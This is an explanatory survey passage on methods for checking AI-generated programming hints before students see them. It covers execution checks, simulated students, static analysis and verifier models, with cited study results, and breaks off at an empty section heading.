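Agentic repair left a quarter of the errors in Python and two-thirds in Java. When repair failed, the model had often replaced one invalid import with another. In a test for the web framework Django, the model tried to import `serialize`, was told that this had failed, and then tried `ClassSerializer` twice. The constrained version imported `serializer_factory`, which exists, and produced a correct test.

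Coding agents, which run their own code and react to the results, have the same difficulty. Kitsios and colleagues cite an analysis of eight agents by Chen, Ma and Jiang, in which import errors were the most common, with 1,515 cases or 23% of all errors. Every agent left some in its final solution.

Constrained decoding requires an open-weight model, because the developer has to change the token probabilities while the model is running. Kitsios and colleagues measured the added time in Java, where their system took an average of 16 seconds longer per test with one model and 21 seconds longer with the other. Those are increases of about 8% and 14%, but a student would notice a delay of that length.

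A developer who prefers a commercial model can have an open-weight model write the imports under the constraint and the commercial model write the rest. With GPT-5.2 as the commercial model, this produced 1 to 3 percentage points more correct tests than GPT-5.2 alone, though GPT-5.2 still added invalid imports in three cases. GPT-5.2 alone made import errors in only about 2% of the Python tasks, so checking the finished answer is probably simpler for a Python tutor.

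Valid imports were rarely enough to make a test work. On average, only 14% of the tests that had failed with an import error became correct under constrained decoding. The model had already made one mistake in each of these tests, so the figure would be higher for ordinary answers. Kitsios and colleagues examined 168 Python cases that still failed. The most common cause, in 41 cases, was an attribute error, such as the one caused by calling `remove()` on a string. Another 29 failed because the program's result didn't match the one the model had predicted.

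## Running code before a hint is shown

An execution check runs code, tests or both to see whether advice is correct before the student sees it. Running the code catches attribute errors and wrongly predicted results, which looking up names rarely catches.

Nobody can run a hint written in prose, so the usual check tests a repaired program that stays hidden from the student:

1. Run the student's program on the exercise's tests and record one that fails.
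2. Ask the model for a corrected program.
3. Run the corrected program on all the tests.
4. If it passes, show it to the model next to the student's program and ask for a hint about the difference.
5. If it fails, ask for another correction or send no hint.

Suppose a student's loop for printing a string backwards starts at `len(word)`. A correction that starts at `len(word) - 1` passes, and the model can base its hint on it. A correction that changes something else still raises an IndexError at step 3, so the student never gets a hint based on it. The check shows that the model's fix works, but not that the hint describes it correctly, because the model writes the hint afterwards.

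### A weaker model plays the student

In *Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback*, Phung, Pădurean and colleagues (2023) added a test of the explanation itself. GPT-4 acts as the tutor, and the weaker GPT-3.5 plays a student who has to repair the program.

GPT-4 first makes ten attempts to correct the student's program. Of those that pass the tests, the system picks the one that changes the fewest tokens in the student's code. GPT-4 then receives this corrected program and a failing test, and writes a detailed explanation of the fault and a one-sentence hint. If no attempt passes, GPT-4 writes the explanation and hint without a corrected program, so this system is more lenient than the steps above. At least one attempt passed for 92% to 100% of the programs, depending on the dataset.

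GPT-3.5 now tries to repair the student's program ten times without the explanation and ten times with it. The system runs all 20 results on the tests and releases the hint if

n₂ ≥ n₁ and (n₂ ≥ 5 or n₂ ≥ n₁ + 2.5)

Here n₁ is the number of successful repairs without the explanation, and n₂ is the number with it. n₂ must be no lower than n₁, and it must be either at least five or at least three higher than n₁.

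| Case | n₁ | n₂ | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palindrome exercise, correct explanation | 2 | 6 | Release |
| String-merging exercise, wrong explanation | 8 | 0 | Withhold |
| Invented example: some help, but not enough | 1 | 3 | Withhold |
| Invented example: the student needs no help | 10 | 10 | Release |

In the palindrome exercise, the student's program reversed a list in place and then compared the list with itself, so it accepted every word as a palindrome. GPT-4 explained this correctly, but its hint mentioned Python's "pass-by-reference behavior". That term is loose, because a function that assigns a new list to its parameter does not change the caller's list. The check could not detect the loose wording because the explanation still led to working repairs.

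In the merging exercise, the program had to take letters alternately from two strings, but it started with the wrong string. GPT-4's explanation wrongly attributed the error to how the program cut up the longer string. GPT-3.5 could usually repair the program without an explanation, but never did when given this one. It was also instructed to stop if the explanation was wrong or confusing, so some of its zero scores may mean that it stopped, rather than that its repair failed.

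If the system rejects an explanation, it starts again, making at most three tries. In the merging exercise it rejected all three explanations, so the student would have received no hint. Each try takes 31 model outputs (ten corrections, one explanation with its hint, and 20 repairs), so a single request can take 93. *Hints-In-Browser* (2024) reports that generating more corrections can improve the hint but makes the student wait longer.

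### What the check gained and cost

Withholding hints makes two measurements necessary. Precision is the share of delivered hints that are good, and coverage is the share of requests that get a hint at all:

precision = good hints delivered / hints delivered

coverage = hints delivered / requests

A tutor that answered only the easiest question of the term could have perfect precision and almost no coverage.

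Phung and colleagues tested the system on 79 faulty student programs in Python. Two experienced tutors rated the hints, and a good hint had to be correct, useful, easy to understand and not so detailed that it gave the fix away. The first three columns of results and the last show the share of good hints when every student gets one:

| Programs | GPT-4 alone | With a failing test | With a tested repair too | With the simulated student | Coverage | Human tutors |
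|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic algorithms (25) | 66.0% | 72.0% | 82.0% | 94.7% | 76.0% | 92.0% |
| Regular expressions (24) | 85.4% | 85.4% | 91.7% | 97.6% | 87.5% | 91.7% |
| Data analysis (30) | 78.3% | 85.0% | 93.3% | 95.5% | 73.3% | 91.7% |

Precision was about 95% in all three datasets, with coverage above 70%. That precision is as good as the human tutors', although the tutors answered every request.

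Much of the improvement came before the simulated student's check. The percentages work out to about 70 good hints and 9 bad ones for the 79 programs when GPT-4 was given a failing test and a tested repair. With the simulated student added, the system delivered 62 hints, of which about 60 were good. The extra check withheld about six bad hints and about eleven good ones. For the data-analysis exercise, it withheld one bad hint and seven good ones, which hardly seems worthwhile unless a human tutor can help the students who got no hint. Phung and colleagues suggest providing such a tutor.

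The 95% is also based on only 62 delivered hints, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. Two of the three datasets consist of a single exercise each, and no students took part.

Later classroom tools built on this work keep the hidden repair, but their papers don't describe a simulated student. The tools in *Plan More, Debug Less* (2025) and *Closing the Loop* (2025) run the student's program, ask a model for a corrected one, and write the hint from the two. The *Closing the Loop* tool also lets students pass a request on to an instructor and emails them when the instructor's feedback is ready.

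*Bridging Gaps Between Student and Expert Evaluations of AI-Generated Programming Hints* (Phung, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports how such hints fared in a data-science course at the University of Michigan. Experts applied the same four criteria to 139 hints and judged 105 (76%) good. Unfiltered hints had scored above 90% on the regular-expression and data-analysis exercises, which came from an introductory data-science course for the same kind of online degree. The classroom requests covered more exercises and included empty programs and programs on a completely wrong track, which probably explains some of the drop. The drop suggests that figures from a few selected exercises are too optimistic for a whole course.

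Students found 60 of the 139 hints unhelpful, including 37 that the experts had judged good. One student who was trying to combine several spreadsheets got a hint about the file path. The hint may well have been right about the code, but it didn't address what the student was stuck on, and no test could have revealed that. But student ratings are an uncertain guide to quality. *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff* (Choi, Phung and colleagues, 2025) found that students were less satisfied with AI hints if they had to write a reflection before seeing them, although the reflection made no difference to their immediate performance.

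### Why a stronger simulated student was a worse judge

Phung and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the simulated student. Coverage rose to between 92% and 97%, but precision fell to 84.8% for basic algorithms, 93.5% for regular expressions and 93.1% for data analysis. Across the three datasets, about 68 of the 75 delivered hints (91%) were good. Without a simulated student, 89% were good, so GPT-4 filtered out few bad hints.

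The stated reason is that GPT-4 tended to repair the program correctly even when the explanation was wrong. The rule compares repairs with and without the explanation, so it can detect a bad explanation only if the student model is weak enough to be misled. The model was also warned that the explanation might not cover every bug and instructed to work out the rest itself. This may have made the problem worse, since a strong model can do that.

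If a model's repairs succeed 99% of the time regardless of the explanation it reads, the rule would approve about 91% of explanations on the first try, whether they were true or false. It would reject the rest only because a repair failed by chance. After three tries, it would have approved nearly all of them.

Current models are close to this point on beginners' programs. In tests by Daxerer and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol found 99.9% of planted faults from the code and the task description alone. A developer who updated both models in the 2023 system would probably get a better tutor but a check that does very little. Keeping an old model as the student avoids this, but the check may then reject correct explanations that the old model can't follow. Companies also eventually withdraw old models.

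Telling a strong model to act like a beginner may not be enough either. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the concern that when people learn by teaching a simulated novice, the novice may remain too competent because of what the model learned in training. As the title indicates, the proposed remedy is to make the model forget some of it. *INSIDE the Student's Mind* (2026) includes models trained on real students' work in a beginners' Python course, which predict a student's next attempt from earlier attempts and the feedback on them. Such a model should also reproduce some of the ways students misread hints.

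The most direct comparison is in chess, where *StudentSim* (2026) trained a tutor by rewarding it when a simulated student chose a better move after reading its advice. One version used a student model trained to imitate real players, and the other used GPT-5.4 instructed to play the student. Competitive players, who didn't know which tutor they were reading, rated the first tutor higher for both guidance and accuracy, meaning the share of its replies without a misleading factual error. This fits the 2023 result, but the study is a proof of concept in another subject, and it used the simulated student to train a tutor, not to approve individual hints. *DebugTA* (2025) also uses a simulated student, StuBot, but to evaluate how well a system teaches debugging. The 79 programs from 2023 therefore remain the main evidence for using a simulated student to filter hints.

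### Checking generated code without running it

A less demanding option is static analysis, in which a program examines code without running it. *One Step at a Time* (Birillo, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024) describes a hint system that uses static analysis in JetBrains Academy, which teaches programming inside the company's professional code editors. The courses in the study teach Kotlin.

Their system asks GPT-4 for a list of small steps towards a solution, then for code that carries out the next step, and finally for a sentence describing that code. The student sees the sentence first and can ask for the code. Before either appears, static analysis edits the code:

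- It discards changes to functions that the student doesn't need to change, and keeps only the first relevant function.
- If that function has at most three lines in its body, it uses the teacher's solution instead of the model's code.
- It applies automatic fixes from 30 code-quality checks. One of them turns `month >= 1 && month <= 12` into a test of whether `month` is in the range `1..12`.
- It cuts the change down to one step. If the model has written a whole new function, for example, only the first line survives, with a TODO marker in place of the body.

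These edits control the size and style of the hint. They don't check whether the code solves the exercise, and Birillo and colleagues describe no step that runs the generated code on the exercise's tests.

The researchers' own review suggests that more was needed. Two experts examined hints for 24 failing student programs and found that only 27% were free of misleading information, such as a wrong function or an undefined variable. Only 41% were a suitable next step. The researchers then added most of the edits, began generating the code before the sentence, and reviewed hints for 48 other programs. Suitable next steps rose to 54%, but the share of hints free of misleading information rose only slightly. To save money, the researchers generated the hints for both reviews with GPT-3.5, and they didn't repeat the reviews with GPT-4. The finished system therefore probably does better than these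 rates suggest, and a current model certainly should. Still, the pattern makes sense because most of the edits address a hint's size rather than its accuracy.

### Tested code and false sentences in a Haskell tutor

Amiry and Bengtsson Svanstedt (2026) tested the hidden-program method with recent models for *Trustworthy AI Feedback*, their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. They extended Ask-Elle, which tutors students in Haskell, a language whose programs consist mainly of functions.

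Ask-Elle lets students write a question mark wherever they haven't decided what to put. It compares the unfinished program with solutions from teachers and also tests it on random inputs, checking properties such as whether a list comes out in reverse order. A test that reaches a question mark has no result, so Ask-Elle discards it. If the program matches no teacher's solution and Ask-Elle has discarded most of the tests, it can only report that the student has drifted too far for it to help.

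In those cases, the new version uses a language model to fill in the question marks. Ask-Elle compiles the completed program and runs the tests. If anything fails, the model gets the error messages and can try twice more. The model writes a hint only after a program passes. The hint is two or three sentences long and contains no code.

The thesis tried this on 36 real submissions from 2014 and 2015, with different material in the prompt. The model produced a program that passed within three attempts for this share of them:

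| Added to the task and the student's code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9% | 97.2% |
| The properties to test | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| Teachers' solutions | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Both | 97.2% | 94.4% |

The percentages range from 88.9% to 97.2%, or 32 to 35 of 36 submissions, so the differences between the columns could easily be due to chance. The error messages clearly helped GPT-5.3-Codex, which solved 69% to 75% of the submissions at the first attempt and another 19% to 25% at the second. Typical waits were four to five seconds, though the longest exceeded 90 seconds.

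These percentages concern the hidden programs, not the hints. When Amiry and Bengtsson Svanstedt read a sample of hints side by side, they found false statements in hints that had passed the check. One hint asked what kind of function `concatMap` expects as its second argument, but `concatMap` takes the function first and the list second. Haskell's compiler rejects a call with these arguments reversed, so if the hidden program used `concatMap`, it had them in the right order and the model misdescribed its own working code. The hint came from the configuration whose hints the two readers had preferred most often.

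Another hint was a question about the value `acc`, although the student's program had no variable of that name. Perhaps the model had introduced `acc` when it filled in the question marks, then used the name in the hint even though the student couldn't see it. A program could catch this mistake by comparing the names in the hint with those in the student's code. The `concatMap` mistake is harder to catch because every name in that hint is real.

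The thesis calls such errors rare but doesn't count them, so the share of false hints is unknown. It does show that a success rate near 97% for code can't be used as the accuracy rate for sentences about that code.

### Test cases that nobody ran first

In Heickal and Lan's classroom study, students received GPT-4o mini's feedback without a prior check. The study's dataset, PROGFEED, contains 6,693 submissions from 215 students. Only 66% of the test cases were valid, as the opening section reported. The judging model, GPT-4.1, labelled 92.5% of the prose hints it read as helpful and 5.4% as vague.

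A tutor could easily check each test case by running it before showing it, as the researchers did afterwards, and show only those that the student's program fails and the reference solution passes. Coverage would fall to 66%. If tries failed independently, a second would raise it to 88% and a third to 96%, but they probably don't, since a model that fails on a program once may well fail on it again. Heickal and Lan suggest training a model to predict which test cases are invalid, but where a reference solution exists, running it is simpler and more reliable.

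A tutor could also take only the input from the model, run the reference solution on it, and show the student that result instead of the model's expected output. This would make usable some of the 24% of test cases that both programs failed. *Simulated Interactive Debugging* (2025) proposes much the same for tests that students write, which its system would run on the lecturer's program.

Prose hints can't be checked this way, but they were associated with better results. The odds that a student eventually solved a problem were 2.33 times as high with prose hints as with no AI feedback. For a problem that 80% of students would solve without AI feedback, that corresponds to about 90% with prose hints. Test cases had no clear association with success. Students got feedback only after failing, so the comparison doesn't prove that the hints caused the difference, and the invalid test cases may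 have worsened the results for the valid ones. Still, the comparison is evidence against replacing prose hints with test cases merely because a computer can check them.

### Hiding code makes advice harder to check

In all these systems, teachers don't want the tutor to hand over the solution, so they forbid it to show code. The student gets prose instead, which neither the student nor a checker can run. The hint prompt printed by Phung and colleagues for their Michigan course contains the corrected program and, a few lines later, an instruction not to give the answer or any code. The student receives only the sentence the model writes in response.

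A tutor can generate and test code without showing it to the student, as most of the systems in this section do. In the 2023 experiment, adding a tested repair to the prompt raised the share of good hints in all three datasets. But the tutor can still make mistakes when it turns the tested code into a written hint, and the code itself can be wrong if the test is inadequate.

**Weak or faulty tests.** The regular-expression exercise, which asked students to extract from a file the names of everyone who got a B, had only one test. The repair printed in the paper passes that test, but it looks for two words separated by a space, so it would turn "Mary-Jane Smith" into "Jane Smith".

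Tests can also be too strict. In one Haskell exercise, students write a function that drops every *n*th element of a list. Ask-Elle rejected a program from the model that was equivalent to the teacher's solution, because the random tests included zero and negative values of *n*, for which both programs run forever. Nobody had noticed the problem because Ask-Elle approves anything that matches a teacher's solution without testing it. A fault in the reference material can therefore block a useful hint or let a faulty program pass, depending on which check comes first.

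A hidden program can be correct but still be the wrong basis for a hint if the student is solving the problem another way. Choosing the repair with the fewest changes helps, but even a one-letter change can alter the whole method. In Haskell, `foldl` works through a list from the left and `foldr` from the right. Subtracting the numbers 1, 2 and 3 with a starting value of 0 gives −6 with `foldl` and 2 with `foldr`. For short functions, the JetBrains system uses the teacher's code, which is probably correct but may not resemble what the student was writing.

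A beginner who asks for the next step usually has a program that can't pass any tests yet. The model has to finish the program before a computer can test it, and in doing so it makes decisions that the student hasn't reached. In the Chalmers experiment, the changes typically amounted to about 40% of the length of the longer program, although filling in the question marks accounts for part of that. Even if the JetBrains system tested the model's complete code, it would then cut the code down to one step, and a function with only a TODO marker inside fails the tests however good the advice is.

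To test a hint's wording, Amiry and Bengtsson Svanstedt propose as future work that a model complete the student's program from the hint alone, and that the system compare the result with the program that had already passed. In a similar test in the 2023 experiment, the simulated student received the one-sentence hint instead of the detailed explanation. For basic algorithms, precision fell from 94.7% to 89.3% and coverage from 76% to 56%. A good hint leaves part of the work to the student, so it also gives the simulated student less information. A stronger model could supply what the hint leaves out, but it might also silently correct the tutor's mistakes, such as the 11 in CodeHelp's "Hello World" reply.

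A tutor can also show the student code that isn't the answer. Xiao, Hou and Stamper (2024), in *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices*, gave 12 beginners hints at four levels: where to look, what to do next, example code for a similar problem, and the exact code for the next step. General hints written only in prose were sometimes useless or misleading, especially for questions about syntax. Of 59 cases where the hints were suitable, students made the right change after seeing the similar example in 35 and needed the exact code in only 5. A tutor can run such an example before showing it, and the student can run it too.

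Students can still misapply code that works. One of the 12 copied `gender = row[0]` from an example and overlooked the comment about assuming gender was in the first column. In *Understanding Student Interaction with AI-Powered Next-Step Hints* (Birillo, Rostovskii and colleagues, 2025), a student saw the Kotlin line `var complete: Boolean`, left out the type when retyping it, and got a compilation error. The student needed several attempts to reach `var completed: Boolean = false`, but the compiler rejected each wrong version immediately.

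## Having a second model check the explanation

A hint can be false even when the code behind it has passed every test, as the Haskell hint about `concatMap` showed. Running the code won't catch this kind of error, so a second model, called a verifier, judges the first model's answer before the student sees it. Unlike the simulated student, the verifier doesn't try to repair the program.

### From an answer to a verdict

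An explanation often mixes true and false statements, so one verdict on the whole text hides a lot. EduGuard, the tutor built by Hossain and colleagues, judges the claims separately:

1. Llama 3.1 8B drafts an answer from the question and five retrieved passages of course material.
2. EduGuard splits the draft into single claims and retrieves three passages for each.
3. The verifier estimates the probability that each passage entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the passage has to accept the claim as well.
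4. A claim counts as supported if at least one passage reaches a probability of 0.65.
5. EduGuard works out the share of claims that are unsupported. If the share is no higher than 0.20 and the draft doesn't give away a forbidden solution, the student gets the answer.
6. Otherwise the model rewrites the answer once, using the verifier's findings. If the second draft fails too, EduGuard declines to answer and offers some guidance instead.

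The verifier, DeBERTa-v3-large-MNLI, is a much smaller model that only classifies pairs of texts.

An answer with one unsupported claim in five has an unsupported share of exactly 0.20 and passes, while one in four gives 0.25 and triggers a rewrite. An answer with up to four claims therefore passes only if every claim is supported, but an answer with ten can pass with two unsupported claims. If a four-claim answer fails because of one unsupported claim, adding a supported claim is enough to make it pass without removing the unsupported one.

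Suppose EduGuard had checked CodeHelp's "Hello World" reply against lecture notes on strings and loops. The probabilities below are invented:

| Claim in the reply | True? | Highest probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len()` gives a string's length | Yes | 0.96 | Supported |
| `range()` can count down | Yes | 0.88 | Supported |
| An index picks out one character | Yes | 0.93 | Supported |
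| "Hello World" has 11 characters | Yes | 0.30 | Unsupported |
| Its indices run from 11 down to 0 | No | 0.05 | Unsupported |

Two of the five claims are unsupported, a share of 0.40, so the model has to rewrite the reply. But one of the two is true, and the verifier rejected it only because no passage mentioned the length of that string. If the lecturer had used "Hello World" as an example and stated its length, only the false claim would have been unsupported. The share would then have been 0.20, and the student would have received the reply with the mistake in it.

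Models of this kind can usually distinguish a passage that contradicts a claim from one that doesn't mention it. EduGuard's rule uses only the probability of entailment, so it treats the two cases alike, even though a contradiction is much stronger evidence of a mistake.

### What the verifier added

Hossain and colleagues tested EduGuard on 600 questions and compared it with simpler tutors. Three teaching assistants rated the answers without knowing which system had produced them. "Hallucination" here means the share of claims the tutor presents as fact without support from the evidence.

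| Tutor | Correct answers | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B with a tutoring prompt | 82.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with the same kind of prompt | 84.2% | 14.9% |
| Llama with retrieval | 84.8% | 10.8% |
| Llama with retrieval and course rules | 87.4% | 7.9% |
| Llama with retrieval, checking its own answer | 88.1% | 7.2% |
| EduGuard | 90.1% | 4.9% |

On 150 questions about CS50 from public forums, EduGuard answered 86.7% correctly, compared with 84.0% for the self-checking version. EduGuard's hallucination rate was 6.8%, compared with 9.2% for the self-checking version. The ranges of uncertainty overlap.

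Without the verifier, correct answers fell from 90.1% to 86.8%, and hallucination rose from 4.9% to 10.0%. When Llama checked its own output, hallucination was 7.7%, so self-checking achieved a little under half of the reduction that the second model did.

However, EduGuard without its verifier hallucinated more often (10.0%) than the tutor with only retrieval and course rules (7.9%), even though it has both of those plus a component that chooses the type of help. Chance could explain the difference. Compared with that simpler tutor, everything EduGuard adds, including the verifier, reduced hallucination by 3.0 percentage points, not 5.1.

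A stricter limit on unsupported claims catches more of them but also blocks more good answers:

| Highest share allowed | Hallucination | Good answers needlessly refused or rewritten | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.8% | 18.6% | 87.9% |
| 0.15 | 4.3% | 13.8% | 89.0% |
| 0.20 | 4.9% | 9.7% | 90.1% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 7.1% | 89.6% |
| 0.30 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 88.8% |

The strictest limit produced the fewest unsupported claims but also the fewest correct answers, perhaps because rewriting a good answer can spoil it. The researchers' default of 0.20 gave the most correct answers, but they appear to have compared the limits on the same questions they used for the main results, which would slightly inflate those results.

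### Unsupported is not the same as false

Only 58.7% of GPT-4o mini's claims had support in the course material, which it hadn't seen, but 84.2% of its answers were correct. A claim can also have support and still be false if the course notes are wrong or out of date. EduGuard's 4.9% is therefore not the share of its claims that are false, and about one in ten of its answers was still incorrect.

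The figures also don't fit the paper's formulas, which define grounding as the share of all claims that are supported and hallucination as the share that are unsupported. The two should total 100%, but they total 94.3% for EduGuard (89.4% grounding and 4.9% hallucination) and only 73.6% for GPT-4o mini. The written definition of hallucination covers only claims "presented as factual feedback", so the raters may have left out suggestions and hedged remarks. If every unsupported claim counted, the hallucination rates would be 10.6% for EduGuard and 41.3% for GPT-4o mini.

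Some features of the test limit how widely its results apply. Two instructors and three teaching assistants wrote the 600 questions for the study, including 60 that tried to extract full solutions and 60 that mixed Bangla and English. The tutor's model was small, and a stronger one would make fewer mistakes for the verifier to find. In a pilot with ten students, scores averaged 81.2% after using EduGuard and 74.2% after using GPT-4o mini. With so few students, the difference could be due to chance. The pilot also didn't test EduGuard without its verifier, so it can't show what the checking contributed.

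Hossain and colleagues also concede that some claims have to be checked by running code. They attribute 24% of the errors they examined to reasoning about code that the verifier couldn't judge by comparing texts. No lecture note entails "your loop on line 4 stops one item early", so a verifier that applies its rule strictly will reject that statement whether or not it is true, and it is often the statement the student most needs. The researchers recommend adding some code execution.

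### A dean for AI tutors

A verifier can also judge feedback directly, without a store of evidence. Qian, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dean of LLM Tutors*, proposed a model that reads the assignment, the student's work and the tutor's feedback, then approves the feedback or asks for a new version. It scores 16 features, of which 13 concern teaching quality and three are the types of hallucination described in the opening section:

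| Type | Example for a programming tutor |
|---|---|
| Conflicts with the input | Criticizes a `for` loop in a program that has none |
| Conflicts with itself | Calls the loop's limit correct, then tells the student to fix it |
| Conflicts with known facts | States that Python strings have a `remove()` method |

To test the idea, the researchers took 200 submissions for 85 computer-science assignments. A language model had written the submissions to imitate real ones, so that the researchers could publish them. Eight models wrote the feedback, and three researchers labelled it.

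Four OpenAI models then acted as verifiers. With instructions alone, or with instructions and examples, their labels for hallucinations matched the human labels 80% to 86% of the time. This sounds good, but most feedback contains no hallucination, so a verifier that rarely reports one will usually be right. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

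The best verifier, o3-pro, had observed agreement of 0.86 and a kappa of 0.43, which implies chance agreement of about 0.75. Kappa was as low as 0.12 in the other results, while the human coders averaged 0.70.

Even the 0.43 may be too high. While labelling hallucinations, the coders could consult labels and explanations from o3 and o3-pro, two of the four models being tested. Both did much better than GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The coders made the final decisions, but any mistake they accepted from o3-pro would count as a success for that model.

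After further training on 100 labelled examples, GPT-4.1 agreed with the labels 79.8% of the time on average across all 16 features, compared with 78.3% for the human coders. The claim in the paper's abstract that the model reached the level of human experts holds for this average. On hallucinations, it did worse than o3-pro, and its accuracy fell to 63% when it was trained on the coders' written explanations instead. Qian and colleagues tested only the verdicts, so their results don't show whether rejecting and rewriting feedback would have improved it.

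### Bad feedback that verifiers approve

A tutor's developer needs to know how much good feedback the verifier approves and how much bad feedback it catches. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, measured both for feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Human experts labelled nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six models and found 453 (7.6%) invalid. Fourteen models then judged the same feedback. They also saw the exercise, the test results and a corrected program from the model that had written the feedback.

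Most of the verifiers approved more than 96% of the good feedback but caught less than 25% of the bad. Taking these limits as the actual rates, this is what would happen to 1,000 pieces of feedback, of which 76 are bad:

| Verifier | Bad feedback caught | Good feedback withheld | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 92.4% |
| Typical single model | 19 | 37 | 94.0% |
| Four of 14 models can veto | 23 | 42 | 94.4% |
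| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 150 | 95.6% |

The typical verifier withholds about two good pieces of feedback for every bad one it catches, and 57 of the 76 bad ones still reach students. It is right 90.6% of the time, while approving everything would be right 92.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most bad feedback but also rejected the most good feedback.

Adding more verifiers helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19% of the bad feedback, and rejecting any feedback that at least four of them flagged caught 31%. All 14 missed the same quarter or so of the bad feedback (the paper gives both 26% and 29%), so no voting rule could have caught it.

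In 91 of the 453 cases, the bad feedback referred to something that wasn't in the student's program. Comparing the names in the feedback with those in the program would catch many of these errors without a language model, including `acc` in the Haskell hint.

These rates also affect how to read studies that use a model to count mistakes. In Heickal and Lan's course, GPT-4.1 labelled 2.0% of the prose hints incorrect. If it caught only a quarter of the incorrect hints and never rejected a correct one, the real figure would be 8%. Jain and colleagues show how to correct such counts using a sample of human labels:

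share approved = g × a + (1 − g) × (1 − c)

Here g is the share of feedback that is good, a is the share of good feedback the verifier approves, and c is the share of bad feedback it catches. With human labels for five of the six tutor models, the method estimated g for the sixth to within 1.2 percentage points. A developer can use this estimate to judge how much of the feedback is bad, but not which pieces to withhold.

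The verifiers in that study are now at least a year old. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) describes a newer test, in which 12 people and three models judged 24 explanations of failing Python programs. The models agreed with individual people 86% of the time, on average, about whether an explanation had identified the problem. The researchers consider this reliable enough to use the models in place of people. But the people passed 91% of the explanations, so a verifier that passed everything would have agreed with them more often. The test included too few bad explanations to show whether a model would catch one.

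### Why a model misses its own mistakes

Suppose a tutor's model has learned an incorrect indexing rule and gives 11 as the last index of an 11-letter string. If a developer has the same model check the reply, it will probably apply the same rule and approve it. A second reading can catch a slip, such as a miscopied number, but it gives the model no new knowledge.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared self-checking with verification by a model from the same family and by one from a different family, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. They measured the gain from a verifier as the precision with it minus the precision without it. By this measure, the typical verifier in the table above gains 1.6 percentage points. Self-checking gained the least, a verifier from the same family somewhat more, and one from a different family the most. Models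 approved each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more alike.

Stronger models gained less from checking their own answers, and Lu and colleagues suggest this is because these models already check their work while answering. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their answers, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Verifiers also helped more with mathematics and logic than with facts, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. None of the problems involved programming feedback, but the same difference probably applies to a tutor's claims. A verifier can check a claim about a loop by working through it step by step, but checking whether `range()` includes its last number requires knowledge of how Python defines it.

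Self-checking isn't always the worst choice. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on mathematical proofs, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own answers, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's answers, so Gemini's errors may simply have been hard to spot. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three verifiers, couldn't find the stronger models' errors, so pairing a strong tutor with a cheap verifier to save money may not work.

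A different model isn't fully independent either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten verifiers, and the link was stronger among the most accurate models, even those from different companies. If two verifiers each make an error on a share p of answers and their errors have correlation ρ, the share on which both are wrong is

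p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

If two models are each wrong 10% of the time, both will be wrong on 1% of explanations if their errors are independent, and on 2.9% if their errors have a correlation of 0.21. Checking with a second model still helps, but agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if their errors were independent.

EduGuard tries to avoid the problem by using a different kind of model as the verifier. Its developers call the verifier architecturally separate rather than independent, because both models learned from text on the web. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) supports their caution. It compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions and found that the two kinds still made many of the same errors.

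### Looking for contradictions

A verifier can also question a model and check whether its answers are consistent, most simply by asking the same question several times and comparing the replies. Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, tried this on 1,756 explanations from three systems that repair programs automatically. Human reviewers had found 69% of the explanations wrong. Repeated questioning caught only 9% to 38% of the wrong ones, depending on the system, because a model that makes a mistake tends to repeat it.

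Their own method changes the program instead:

1. Rewrite the faulty program in five ways that keep the fault and five ways that change what the program does, for example by replacing `>=` with `>`.
2. Ask the model to explain how to fix each version.
3. Ask it whether each explanation also applies to the original program. The answer should be yes for the five versions with the same fault and no for the other five.
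4. Reject the original explanation if more than half of the answers are wrong, counting "not sure" as half a wrong answer.

This caught between half and nearly three-quarters of the wrong explanations. The researchers also tried giving step 3 to Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than those behind the repair systems:

| Repair system and its model | Wrong explanations caught: same model / Claude | Correct explanations rejected: same model / Claude |
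|---|---|---|
| ThinkRepair, CodeLlama 13B | 72% / 75% | 23% / 40% |
| MORepair, CodeLlama 13B | 70% / 79% | 28% / 40% |
| ReInFix, GPT-4o | 50% / 48% | 9% / 20% |

Claude caught slightly more wrong explanations in two of the three cases but rejected many more correct ones in all three. The method checks whether a model contradicts itself, and some of that evidence is lost when another model answers the questions, so the result doesn't show that strong outside models are poor verifiers in general. Nguyen Tung and colleagues didn't ask Claude directly whether the original explanation was right.

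The method's rejections would also be less reliable in a classroom, where far fewer explanations are wrong. If 76 of 1,000 explanations were wrong, then at its rates for ReInFix the method would catch 38 of them and reject 83 good ones. Each check takes 20 more requests to a model, so the student would have to wait.

### Giving the verifier the right answer

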